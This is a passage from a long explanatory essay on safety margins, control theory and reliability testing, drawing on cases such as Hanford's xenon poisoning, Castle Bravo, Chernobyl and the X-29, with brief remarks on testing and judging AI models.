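Even so, the losses were greater at every temperature. The smallest margin was a factor of about 1.6, at roughly a hundred billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb far larger than any under consideration, and in such a large volume of hot air the electrons would lose still more energy to light. The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a spreading fire, but wrote that the argument was complex, lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and needed more work.

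This was a bound, like the furnace's maximum output of 6,000 watts. It did not depend on knowing how well the bomb would work, which the scientists were unsure about. In a betting pool at the first test, their guesses for the size of the explosion ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT.

### Xenon at Hanford

The US government was already negotiating with the chemical company DuPont to build a plutonium factory at Hanford, in Washington state, before Fermi's pile had run. The factory's first reactor, the B Reactor, was designed to run at 250 megawatts, more than a million times the highest power at which Fermi had run his pile, about 200 watts.

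The B Reactor started up on 26 September 1944 and shut down the next day for no obvious reason. "The reactor went dead, just plain dead!" the physicist Leona Woods Marshall recalled, in Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. Later it started again. Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont plotted the readings that night and saw the pattern of a radioactive decay, as he recalled in National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*. The physicist John Wheeler suggested that radioactive iodine, a fission product, was decaying into xenon-135, and Fermi confirmed it by calculation. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons thousands of times more readily than uranium-235 does. It built up over several hours and stopped the reaction. Then the xenon decayed, and the reaction could start again. A pile running at 200 watts makes too little xenon for anyone to have noticed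 the effect.

More fuel would supply enough extra neutrons to overcome the xenon, and the reactor had room for it. The original design had 1,500 fuel channels, but the finished reactor had 2,004 (Department of Energy, 2020). Accounts of the reason differ. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post, Wheeler had warned that products like xenon might poison the reaction, and George Graves, a DuPont engineer, insisted on spare room in case they did. Dale Babcock, who worked with Graves, described a more general doubt in a recollection published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He wrote that the two of them had told DuPont's management that the reactor would probably fall short of 250 megawatts. The shield parts through which workers would insert the fuel were nearly ready to ship, so the company had to change them quickly. Some of the scientists complained that DuPont was being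 too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The reactor delivered its first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day.

Hanford is a very good argument for safety margins, because an engineer can add a third more channels without knowing what they will be needed for. But the engineers were also somewhat lucky that the unpredicted effect shut the reactor down, since an equally large error in the other direction would have made the power run away. Although the physicists had failed to predict the shutdown, their theory let them explain it almost at once and work out that extra fuel would fix it. Without the theory, the operators might have spent months replacing pumps and instruments.

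### Castle Bravo

The error in the other direction came ten years later, on 1 March 1954, when the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in a test code-named Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the predicted yield at 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts it at 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

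A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy by fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The Bravo device made its own tritium during the explosion. Its fuel combined deuterium with lithium, and a neutron that hits a lithium-6 nucleus turns it into tritium and helium. Only 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6. The other 60 per cent was lithium-7, which a fast enough neutron also breaks into tritium and helium, leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions. The designers had expected the lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing.

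The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and exposed servicemen, the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and several hundred people on nearby islands. One of the fishermen died. US authorities had to evacuate whole atolls after the radioactive dust already arrived.

The designers had allowed for some error. According to Sonicbomb, an enthusiasts' website and a fairly weak source, Carson Mark, the head of the theoretical design division at Los Alamos, thought the yield might be as much as 20 per cent above the calculated figure. If so, his margin was reasonable for an error in the numbers, but not for a reaction missing from the calculation. An engineer can estimate the error in a measured quantity by repeating the measurement, but has no similar way to estimate the size of an effect that the calculation leaves out.

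The designers also could not have relied on small steps, as aircraft makers do, because this was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with this kind of dry fuel. They understood what had gone wrong once they had the result, and could correct later designs, but this came too late for the islanders.

### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep reactor 4's cooling pumps running. A power surge destroyed the reactor. The fullest official account of the physics is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised their own 1986 report.

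In many power reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In the Chernobyl design, the RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons and the water mainly absorbed them. More steam therefore meant fewer lost neutrons, more power and still more steam. Other effects outweighed this one in normal operation and kept the reactor stable, but they were too weak to do so at low power with most of the control rods out.

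In a reactor in regular use, steam strengthened the reaction, though the design documents stated that it would weaken it. Calculations after the accident showed that with the fuel partly used, as it usually was, a complete loss of cooling water would add reactivity equal to four to five times the delayed-neutron fraction. With the illustrative numbers used above for delayed neutrons, the power would then grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) in about 0.04 seconds, while the emergency rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

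The rods also had a fault. Each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there instead of weakening it. Engineers had discovered this in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which had reactors of the same type. The chief designer informed the other plants and said he would change the rods, but never did. Restrictions on fully withdrawing the rods never came into force either, apparently because many in the industry thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

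They arose during the test. Xenon had built up after a long reduction in power, as it had at Hanford, and the operators withdrew rods to keep the reaction going. They could not reach the planned 700 megawatts and decided to run the test at 200. No rule forbade this, although the IAEA's advisers thought one should have. The instructions required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, later calculations estimated that the core had the equivalent of eight shortly before the test began.

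The operators probably did not know this. The computer that calculated the figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation. Even if they had known the number, they would have misjudged its importance. They thought the minimum was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core, and nobody had told them that with too few rods inserted, steam would make the power climb. At low power they also had no working detectors inside the core. Like Wiener's patient who cannot feel his legs, they lacked feedback from what they were trying to control, and they also had a faulty shutdown system.

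Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. The IAEA's advisers thought that the falling flow of water probably began it, and that the emergency shutdown may have been decisive. In 1986, relying on what Soviet officials told them, they had put most of the blame on the operators. In 1992 they gave more weight to the design, but still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned state. Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior officer on duty that night, blamed the design entirely in *How it was* (Dyatlov, 1991). He had served four years in prison and was not a neutral witness, but the advisers' second report supports much of his case, and several of the supposed violations turned out not to have broken any rule.

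Chernobyl is rather poor evidence that experts cannot predict how complex machines will behave, though it is often taken as proof. Reisch (2007), in *Nuclear Reactor Control*, recalled that in the mid-1960s he had analysed a different boiling-water design for his doctorate and found that, for some values of its characteristics, a small disturbance would cause an avalanche of power. The accident did not surprise him. The IAEA's advisers believed that an independent review would surely have found the Chernobyl reactor's faults. An accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad in 1975 had also pointed to the same weaknesses, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know its cause.

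People who were not running the reactor each knew part of the danger. A predictive theory had made it possible to find that danger beforehand, but somebody still had to do the calculation for the actual core, change the rods and tell the operators. Feedback from accidents also has to be acted on, and the Soviet nuclear industry wasted that too.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Safety calculations usually end with a number, and readers tend to take that number as the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that it is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

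P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

An expert's report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The sound case then contributes just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the flawed case contributes a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

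An even smaller probability in the report would therefore be no more reassuring. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, began its experiments, some people feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. With the same assumptions about mistakes, the total probability would still be one in a million.

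Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into three kinds. A calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The theory can be wrong or incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years without knowing that radioactivity heats it. Or the theory can be adequate but the model derived from it can leave out something important. They put Castle Bravo in this last group. By their account, the forecast was 4 to 8 megatons, and the result was nearly double the upper figure. The physicists who made this error were among the best in the world and knew that the stakes were high.

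To gauge how often such arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Retraction is a crude measure, because many flawed papers stay in print and some retractions are for fraud. A closer example comes from an earlier accelerator at Brookhaven, in New York state, where physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of a disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth and the Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to observe a planet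 that had not survived.

When they repaired the argument, however, the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year. Most flawed safety arguments probably still have true conclusions. The total risk therefore depends heavily on P(X | not A), which is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the first example falls from one in a million to two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. Their formula is therefore better for showing that a tiny risk estimate is overconfident than for producing a correct one.

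Some critics object that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. That is true of a moderate estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Others object that any argument might be wrong, so by this reasoning nobody could ever declare anything safe. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument helps because both would have to fail. The safety case for the LHC had this form. Theory implied that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably carry an electric charge, and stars would easily trap the charged black holes made by natural collisions. Even if they had no charge, very dense stars have survived such collisions for ages, which showed that the black holes could not grow fast enough to matter.

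By this standard, LA-602 looks weaker than its conclusion suggests, though stronger than the Bravo forecast. That forecast was wrong by a factor of more than two, while the smallest margin in LA-602 was 1.6. But that margin remained after the physicists had exaggerated the danger at every doubtful step, and the bombs of the time could not have heated enough air to come near it. A reaction they had overlooked would have had to overcome both obstacles to burn the atmosphere. That would justify a low value for P(X | not A), but the same physicists made both parts of the argument, and they could not check it on a smaller fire.

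## What does control theory prove about the need for a model?

Control theory is the branch of mathematics that engineers use to design thermostats, autopilots and other devices that correct errors. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) contains one of the field's most cited theorems, which is much weaker than the paper's claim that nobody can regulate a complex system well without modelling it. That claim would support people who want a theory first. Later theorems come closer to it, and the mathematics of feedback sets fairly exact limits on how much people can control with very little knowledge.

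### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby consider a system that can be in several states and a regulator that can make several responses. The state and the response together determine the outcome. A house in three kinds of weather is enough to show how the theorem works:

| Weather | Heat | Furnace off | Open the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | cold | freezing |
| Mild | hot | comfortable | comfortable |
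| Hot | stifling | hot | comfortable |

They define a successful regulator as one that makes the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure this variation by the entropy of the outcomes, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. H is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

Suppose the weather is cold half the time, and a regulator tosses a coin on cold days between heating and leaving the furnace off, but responds correctly on other days. The house is then comfortable three quarters of the time and cold the rest, so the entropy of the outcome, H, is 0.81 bits. If the regulator heats on every cold day, H falls to zero. The proof generalises this by showing that whenever a regulator mixes two responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it could lower H by shifting towards the response whose outcome is more common overall, so the best regulator never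 mixes them.

In mild weather, turning the furnace off and opening the window work equally well. A regulator that chooses between them by coin toss is as good as any other, but Conant and Ashby call it unnecessarily complex. They prove only that the simplest of the best regulators has exactly one response to each state of the system. Its response is therefore a function of that state, and anyone who knows the function and the weather can predict what the regulator will do.

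Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system, but only in a very weak sense of the word. One of the simplest of the best regulators in the table heats in cold weather and opens the window otherwise, so it responds the same way to mild and hot days. In a deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees all year, the best regulator always does nothing, which is also a function of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that a regulator that always does the same thing meets the definition, but its behaviour is no evidence that it contains a model. The measure of success is odd too, since a heater that kept the house at 40 degrees every day would also have an entropy of zero.

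Conant and Ashby's argument about the timing of information is more convincing. When a cow's blood gets colder, its brain increases the heat from its muscles and liver. But if icy air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin react to the cold and its blood gets warmer without cooling first. The first response is regulation by error, which always leaves some error because it starts only after an error has occurred. Only a regulator that responds to the cause of a disturbance can, in principle, prevent the error altogether, and its designer has to know what the causes are and what each will do.

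### Can a doorstop have a model?

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. Their own theorem covers all good regulators, but it uses a different definition of a model.

Virgo and colleagues start with a range of acceptable conditions, such as a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Suppose that a thermostat and its room, started in a suitable state, will stay in that range for ever. An observer can list the combinations of thermostat state and room state that keep them there. For each thermostat state, the list gives a set of possible room states, which the observer can treat as the thermostat's "belief" about the room. They proved that these sets change over time in the same way as the beliefs of a person who reasons correctly from what the thermostat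 senses and does, though this person may also forget things. In this sense, every good regulator has a model.

The model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always that the door is in an acceptable position and will stay there. The theorem applies equally to a doorstop and to a detective who eliminates suspects one by one. Virgo and colleagues say that the beliefs are partly the observer's choice, and they do not conclude that designers must begin by building a model.

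Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. They proved it for linear systems, in which doubling the cause doubles the effect. If a controller must cancel a lasting disturbance completely, even after the controlled system's properties shift a little, it must contain a mechanism that can generate the same kind of signal as the disturbance. To cancel a steady push, it needs a part that can hold a steady value, and to cancel a hum at 50 cycles per second, it needs a part that oscillates at that frequency. This mechanism is a model in a much more substantial sense, but it is a model of the disturbance and can be tiny.

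### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem that is much closer to the old slogan. People use the term "world model" for anything from video generators to simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes, so a strict definition is welcome. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates, within a known error, of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

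Their agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps in a row. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They proved that anyone can then work out each P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If n is 101, δ is 0.1 and the true probability is one half, the error is at most 0.075. This bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can pursue longer goals.

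The method works like a series of bets. Suppose a robot has to cross a slippery step 100 times. An experimenter gives it two ways to succeed. It can press the left button and then slip at most k times, or press the right button and then slip more than k times. A capable robot presses the button with the better odds, so it chooses the right button when k is small and switches to the left as k increases. The value of k at which it switches is close to the number of slips it should expect, and dividing that value by 100 gives an estimate of the probability of a slip. A robot without that information would press the button with the worse odds too often to meet the assumed success rate.

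Richens and colleagues tested the method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random. The guarantee is weaker for agents that choose partly at random, and it requires δ to be below one half.

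There are two important exceptions. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any probabilities, and Richens and colleagues proved that nobody could recover a model from its choices. A capable agent may also lack information about rare events. With the same n and δ as before, the permitted error for an event with a probability of one in a thousand is nearly five in a thousand. The agent may therefore be very good at achieving its goals even if nobody can tell from its behaviour whether an accident is rare or impossible.

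The theorem also concerns what the agent contains, which its operators may be unable to access. Richens and colleagues hope that operators will extract the model and use it to check plans for safety. But even their small experiment had 2,000 probabilities to recover, and an environment described by only 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 states, so no operator could read the full list of probabilities. Even a complete list would describe only the environment. The theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so an operator who didn't know the goal could have a perfect copy of the model and still not know what the agent would do. Richens and colleagues add that they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan.

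This gap matters to the dispute about predictive theories because a theorem that a machine must contain a good model of its world does not imply that people have, or need, a good model of the machine.

### The steam governor

James Watt fitted a governor to his steam engines in 1788, long before thermodynamics was developed. Two heavy balls hang from a spindle that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. If the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. The governor responds only to speed and works without information about the quality of the coal or how many machines the engine is driving.

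Many governors had a fault that engineers called hunting, in which the engine ran alternately too fast and too slow, sometimes with growing swings. The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell analysed the problem in *On Governors* (1868). He left out most of the mechanical detail and wrote equations for small deviations from the desired speed. A deviation can grow or shrink steadily, or it can oscillate with growing or shrinking swings. Maxwell showed that the roots of a polynomial determine which of these happens. The engineer wants all of the roots to have negative real parts, so that deviations die out.

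His method works well on a simplified version of Watt's governor. Let x be the deviation in speed and y the deviation in the position of the balls. When the balls are too far out, the engine slows, so Jx′ = −cy, where J is the inertia of the engine and c is the strength of the valve's effect. Excess speed pushes the balls outwards, while their weight and friction resist, so my″ = bx − ky − fy′. Here m is the mass of the balls, b the outward push per unit of excess speed, k the pull back towards the normal position, and f the friction. Together these equations give a cubic polynomial, whose roots all have negative real parts if and only if

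f × k × J > m × b × c.

A heavier flywheel therefore reduces hunting, while heavier balls or a more sensitive valve make it worse. Without friction, the condition fails whatever the other quantities are. This probably explains why hunting got worse as machinists made smoother parts, since friction in the older governors had damped the swings.

To satisfy this condition, an engineer needs six quantities, none of which comes from thermodynamics. Rough values are enough because the condition is an inequality. An engineer who makes the left side three times the right can be quite wrong about several of them and still satisfy it.

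### Integral action

Watt's governor also leaves a steady error. A heavier load needs a wider valve opening, but the valve opens wider only when the balls hang lower, so the engine settles at a slightly lower speed. The same thing happens in a heated house. If it is 0°C outside, the house loses 200 watts for each degree above that, and the furnace supplies 600 watts for each degree the house is below 20°C. The house settles at 15°C, where the furnace supplies 3,000 watts and the house loses the same amount.

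Engineers remove this error with integral action, in which the controller adds up the error over time and sets its response according to the running total. Karl Johan Åström, a control engineer at Lund University, explains in his lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020) that if the system settles, the error must be zero, because any other error would keep changing the total and therefore the controller's response.

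In the house, the total rises until the furnace supplies 4,000 watts and the room reaches 20 degrees. If someone leaves a window ajar and the house starts losing 280 watts per degree, the total rises again until the furnace supplies 5,600 watts. Nobody has to measure the loss or know about the window. By the internal model principle, this is enough because the lasting disturbance is steady and a running total can hold a steady value.

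Åström's argument also holds for nonlinear systems, but only if the system settles. If the controller responds too strongly to the accumulated error, the temperature will swing up and down. If the controller cools the room when it should heat it, integral action will make the error grow. The designer still has to know which way a correction moves the system, and roughly how strong and how slow its effect is.

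### How late can a correction arrive?

A deviation in an unstable system keeps growing, whereas a cooling room stops getting colder when it reaches the outside temperature. A late correction to an unstable system may therefore be useless, and engineers can calculate how late a correction can come and still work.

Suppose that a deviation x grows at a rate a, so that x′ = ax. A controller applies a correction of strength k in proportion to x, but because of slow measurement or slow machinery, the correction acts after a delay d. Then

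x′(t) = ax(t) − kx(t − d).

If x changes slowly, the old reading x(t − d) is roughly x − dx′. Substituting this gives (1 − kd)x′ = −(k − a)x. The deviation shrinks only if k > a, so that the correction outweighs the growth, and kd < 1, so that the controller does not overcorrect from old readings. Both conditions can hold only if **ad < 1**.

The exact calculation gives the same limit. At the edge of stability, the deviation oscillates without growing or shrinking, which requires tan θ/θ = 1/(ad), where θ is the angle through which the oscillation turns during the delay. For angles between 0 and 90 degrees, tan θ is always greater than θ, so the equation has no solution once ad reaches 1, and no value of k will work. A controller that also responds to how fast the deviation is changing can raise the limit to 2.

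A deviation that grows at rate a doubles in 0.69/a. In proportional control, the delay must therefore be less than 1.44 doubling times. If a problem doubles every 30 days, the correction has to take effect within about 43 days of the deviation it responds to. This limit leaves no margin for error. Åström recommends keeping the product of the growth rate and the delay below 0.33, which allows about 14 days.

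Balancing a stick on a fingertip shows the effect of the limit. Shorter sticks fall faster, and with a human reaction lag of 0.07 seconds, Åström's rule gives a minimum length of about half a metre. A camera and motor with a delay of 0.02 seconds should be able to balance a stick of 4 centimetres. Fermi's operators had far more time, because delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction so that it took about two minutes to grow by a factor of e. If they reacted within five seconds, the growth rate times the delay, ad, was only about 0.04.

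### Prediction can buy time, at a price

A controller with a model of the system can do better. It calculates how much the deviation has grown since the old reading, allows for the corrections already on their way, and responds to the result. With a perfect model, this works even if ad is greater than 1.

But the calculation multiplies the old reading, and any error in it, by e^(ad), which is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into the delay. If ad is 1, errors grow by a factor of 2.7. If it is 5, they grow by a factor of almost 150, so an error of 1 per cent in the reading becomes larger than the original deviation. Mistakes in the model matter too. If ad is really 5 and the model's growth rate is 10 per cent too low, the calculation will underestimate an uncorrected deviation by about 40 per cent.

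According to Åström's bound, under any linear controller, however well designed, measurement errors at the worst frequency disturb such a system by at least e^(ad) times their own size. New disturbances can also grow through the whole delay before any correction reaches them, even if the model is perfect.

This quantifies Wiener's argument about slow supervisors. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory hears of its losses six months late. If those losses had doubled every month, both they and any error in the first figures would have grown 64-fold by then. To stay in control, the owner would have needed either an excellent theory of the market or a faster report, and the faster report would probably have been cheaper.

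### Bode's integral and the X-29

Feedback that reduces some disturbances makes others worse. Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, published the mathematical law behind this in 1945. For a disturbance of frequency ω, let S be the size of its effect with feedback divided by the size without it. If S is 0.5, feedback halves the disturbance, and if S is 2, feedback doubles it. For a linear system whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies,

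∫ ln S(ω) dω = π × (the sum of the growth rates of all the unstable motions),

where the integral covers all frequencies from zero upwards. The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it harms. In a stable system the right side is zero, so the help and the harm cancel exactly. In an unstable system there is always more harm than help.

A satellite illustrates the stable case. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy compared several controllers for a reaction wheel, which turns a satellite by spinning. Faster controllers suppressed slow disturbances better. But raising the controller's speed from half to one and a half times the normal design value increased the worst amplification of any disturbance from 1.34 to 3.29. An engineer who tested only slow disturbances would have thought the fastest controller was best.

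In his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Honeywell engineer Gunter Stein explained what the law means for dangerous machines. The printed version (Stein, 2003) compares the control engineer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of any. In theory, the engineer could spread the dirt thinly over an infinite range of high frequencies. In practice, the dirt has to fit below a certain frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, because sensors, motors and metal parts respond unpredictably above it.

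His main example was the X-29, an experimental aircraft with wings that swept forwards. At some speeds below that of sound, an uncorrected pitching motion grew at a rate of 6 per second and so doubled in about an eighth of a second. Stein compared flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long. The available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second, or roughly six cycles per second, and the aircraft had to follow commands well up to 3 radians per second. For a simplified curve with these features, Bode's law gives the smallest possible peak amplification as

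e^((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7.

Stein's own figure was about 1.75. Without the instability it would have been below 1.1.

American military standards required the controller to tolerate an extra lag of 45 degrees, or an eighth of a cycle, before the aircraft became unstable. Stein's curve allowed at most 35 degrees. Several teams had tried to meet the standard with automated design methods, and they argued about who was doing it wrong before they accepted that the limit was real. The aircraft flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. It completed 374 test flights without an accident.

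Stein's calculation is a persuasive argument for theory, since the teams could have used a few numbers to work out what to expect from controllers that nobody had designed yet. But the numbers are harder to find than he implied. Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, re-examined the X-29 for NASA. He agreed with the figure of 40, but where Stein had attributed the limit to bending of the airframe and the speed of the computers, Grauer found that it came mainly from the motors that moved the control surfaces and from the control program. He thought an engineer who had to choose the figure early on should probably have used 20, which would have been too pessimistic about the aircraft. With 20, Stein's formula gives a peak of about 3.

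Grauer also noted that a given peak guarantees a minimum tolerance for lag, but the actual tolerance can be higher. In one flight condition, his model of the X-29 had a peak of 1.8 and still tolerated 45 degrees of lag. When he applied the method to NASA's newer X-59, the first estimate from the hardware was too optimistic, although detailed models showed the aircraft had acceptable margins. He concluded that the method is useful for understanding the limits but too imprecise for designing a controller.

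### What each kind of system demands

What an operator needs to know depends mostly on whether errors grow on their own, how soon corrections take effect, and whether any error is acceptable.

| Kind of system | What the designer or operator has to know |
|---|---|
| Errors fade or stay small by themselves | Which way a correction works |
| A steady disturbance causes a lasting error | The same, and roughly how strong and how slow the correction is |
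| Errors grow, but corrections act well within one doubling time | Upper limits on the growth rate, the delay and the size of disturbances |
| Errors grow, and corrections take more than one or two doubling times | A model accurate enough to predict growth over the whole delay |
| The first serious error is unacceptable | The causes of errors, and what each cause will do, before any error appears |

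Only the last two rows require anything like a predictive theory, and that theory need not explain everything. For an unstable aircraft, the model has to cover only a fraction of a second of flight. In the last row, a reliable bound on the worst possible disturbance could replace a detailed forecast, as a furnace's maximum output does.

An unstable system also depends on a working controller at every moment. If the controller of an X-29 fails, the pilot has to eject, whereas a failed thermostat only leaves the house cold. Even the best electronic equipment fails once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours of operation by Stein's estimate, so the X-29 carried three digital control channels and three simpler analogue ones in reserve. The backups used different control laws because a design mistake in identical channels would have made them all fail together.

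### Where the linear mathematics stops

The feedback calculations above, apart from Åström's argument about integral action, assume a linear system whose properties do not change. This is usually a good approximation for small deviations, but it is much less reliable if the system wears out, learns or reacts to the people who control it. For instance, drivers who learn where the speed cameras are no longer respond to them as they did in the first week.

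Real machines can also apply only limited corrections. If a deviation grows by 10 per cent a day and the strongest possible correction removes 5 units a day, control is impossible once the deviation passes 50 units. A linear calculation may correctly show that the system is stable below that point, but it does not apply above it. Stein therefore stressed that feedback with limited strength can stabilise an unstable system only near its normal condition. Even in a stable system such as a heated house, integral action can cause trouble once the furnace reaches full power. If a window is open, the running total of past error keeps rising although the furnace can do no more, and when someone closes the window, the room overheats until the total comes down again.

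Limits on how fast a control can move are just as dangerous. In a simulation of the X-29, Stein found that the aircraft recovered from small commands. Somewhat larger commands made the control surfaces move at their maximum rate, and commands only slightly larger than those sent the aircraft out of control. He saw the same pattern in the records of Chernobyl, where the control rods were moving as fast as they could while the reactor's power rose uncontrollably.

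In February 1989 a prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter crashed on landing because its control surfaces could not move fast enough for its control program. The Gripen was about half as unstable as the X-29, and its engineers knew the theory. They redesigned the program, but another Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993. Their next redesign was successful.

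## How much safety can testing show without a theory?

Engineers who cannot calculate how a machine will behave can still run it many times and count the failures. Statisticians can work out what that count proves without knowing how the machine works inside. If a machine has few users and its failures do little harm, a test with no failures is often enough, but the same result is much less reassuring for a machine that millions of people use every day.

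### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n clean tests can ask how large p would have to be for a run like that to happen only 5 per cent of the time. The answer comes from

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about **3/n**. This means n clean tests show that the failure rate is below 3/n, at 95% confidence.

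A million clean tests therefore show a failure rate below three in a million. If people then use the system a billion times a day, that result is consistent with anything from no failures to about 3,000 a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests, and a single failure in n tests would raise the limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

Under this rule, a short accident-free record is very weak evidence of safety. Singapore's driverless passenger vehicles covered 189,300 kilometres in nine months without injuring anyone (The Business Times, *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*, 2026). Human drivers there have 0.37 accidents per million kilometres, so they would probably have had a clean record over that distance too. By the rule, the vehicles' accident rate could be as high as about 16 per million kilometres,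 about 43 times the human rate. The vehicles would have to drive about 8 million kilometres without an accident to show that they are safer than human drivers.

### Why software engineers gave up on very small numbers

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would expect to wait 114 years.

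Programmers also fix the faults they find, so Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to extrapolate the improvement. After the first repair, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs, and after the sixth it failed on less than 0.1 per cent. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault.

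*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In one military-style command system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a strict tester has to start counting failure-free time again after each repair. The same applies to an AI model after more training, which can change all its weights at once.

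They also asked what a reasonable person should believe after a test with no failures. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, that person must have given even odds on roughly a million hours before it began. The test adds very little to that belief, which has to come from somewhere else.

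AI developers can run tests faster than Butler and Finelli's testers could. A flight computer has to process its inputs in real time, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, so the main obstacle to running a billion tests is money. But every answer also has to be judged, and developers often use another model for this. If that model misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, clean tests give no upper limit on the rate of that kind, however many are run.

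### Driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would therefore have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

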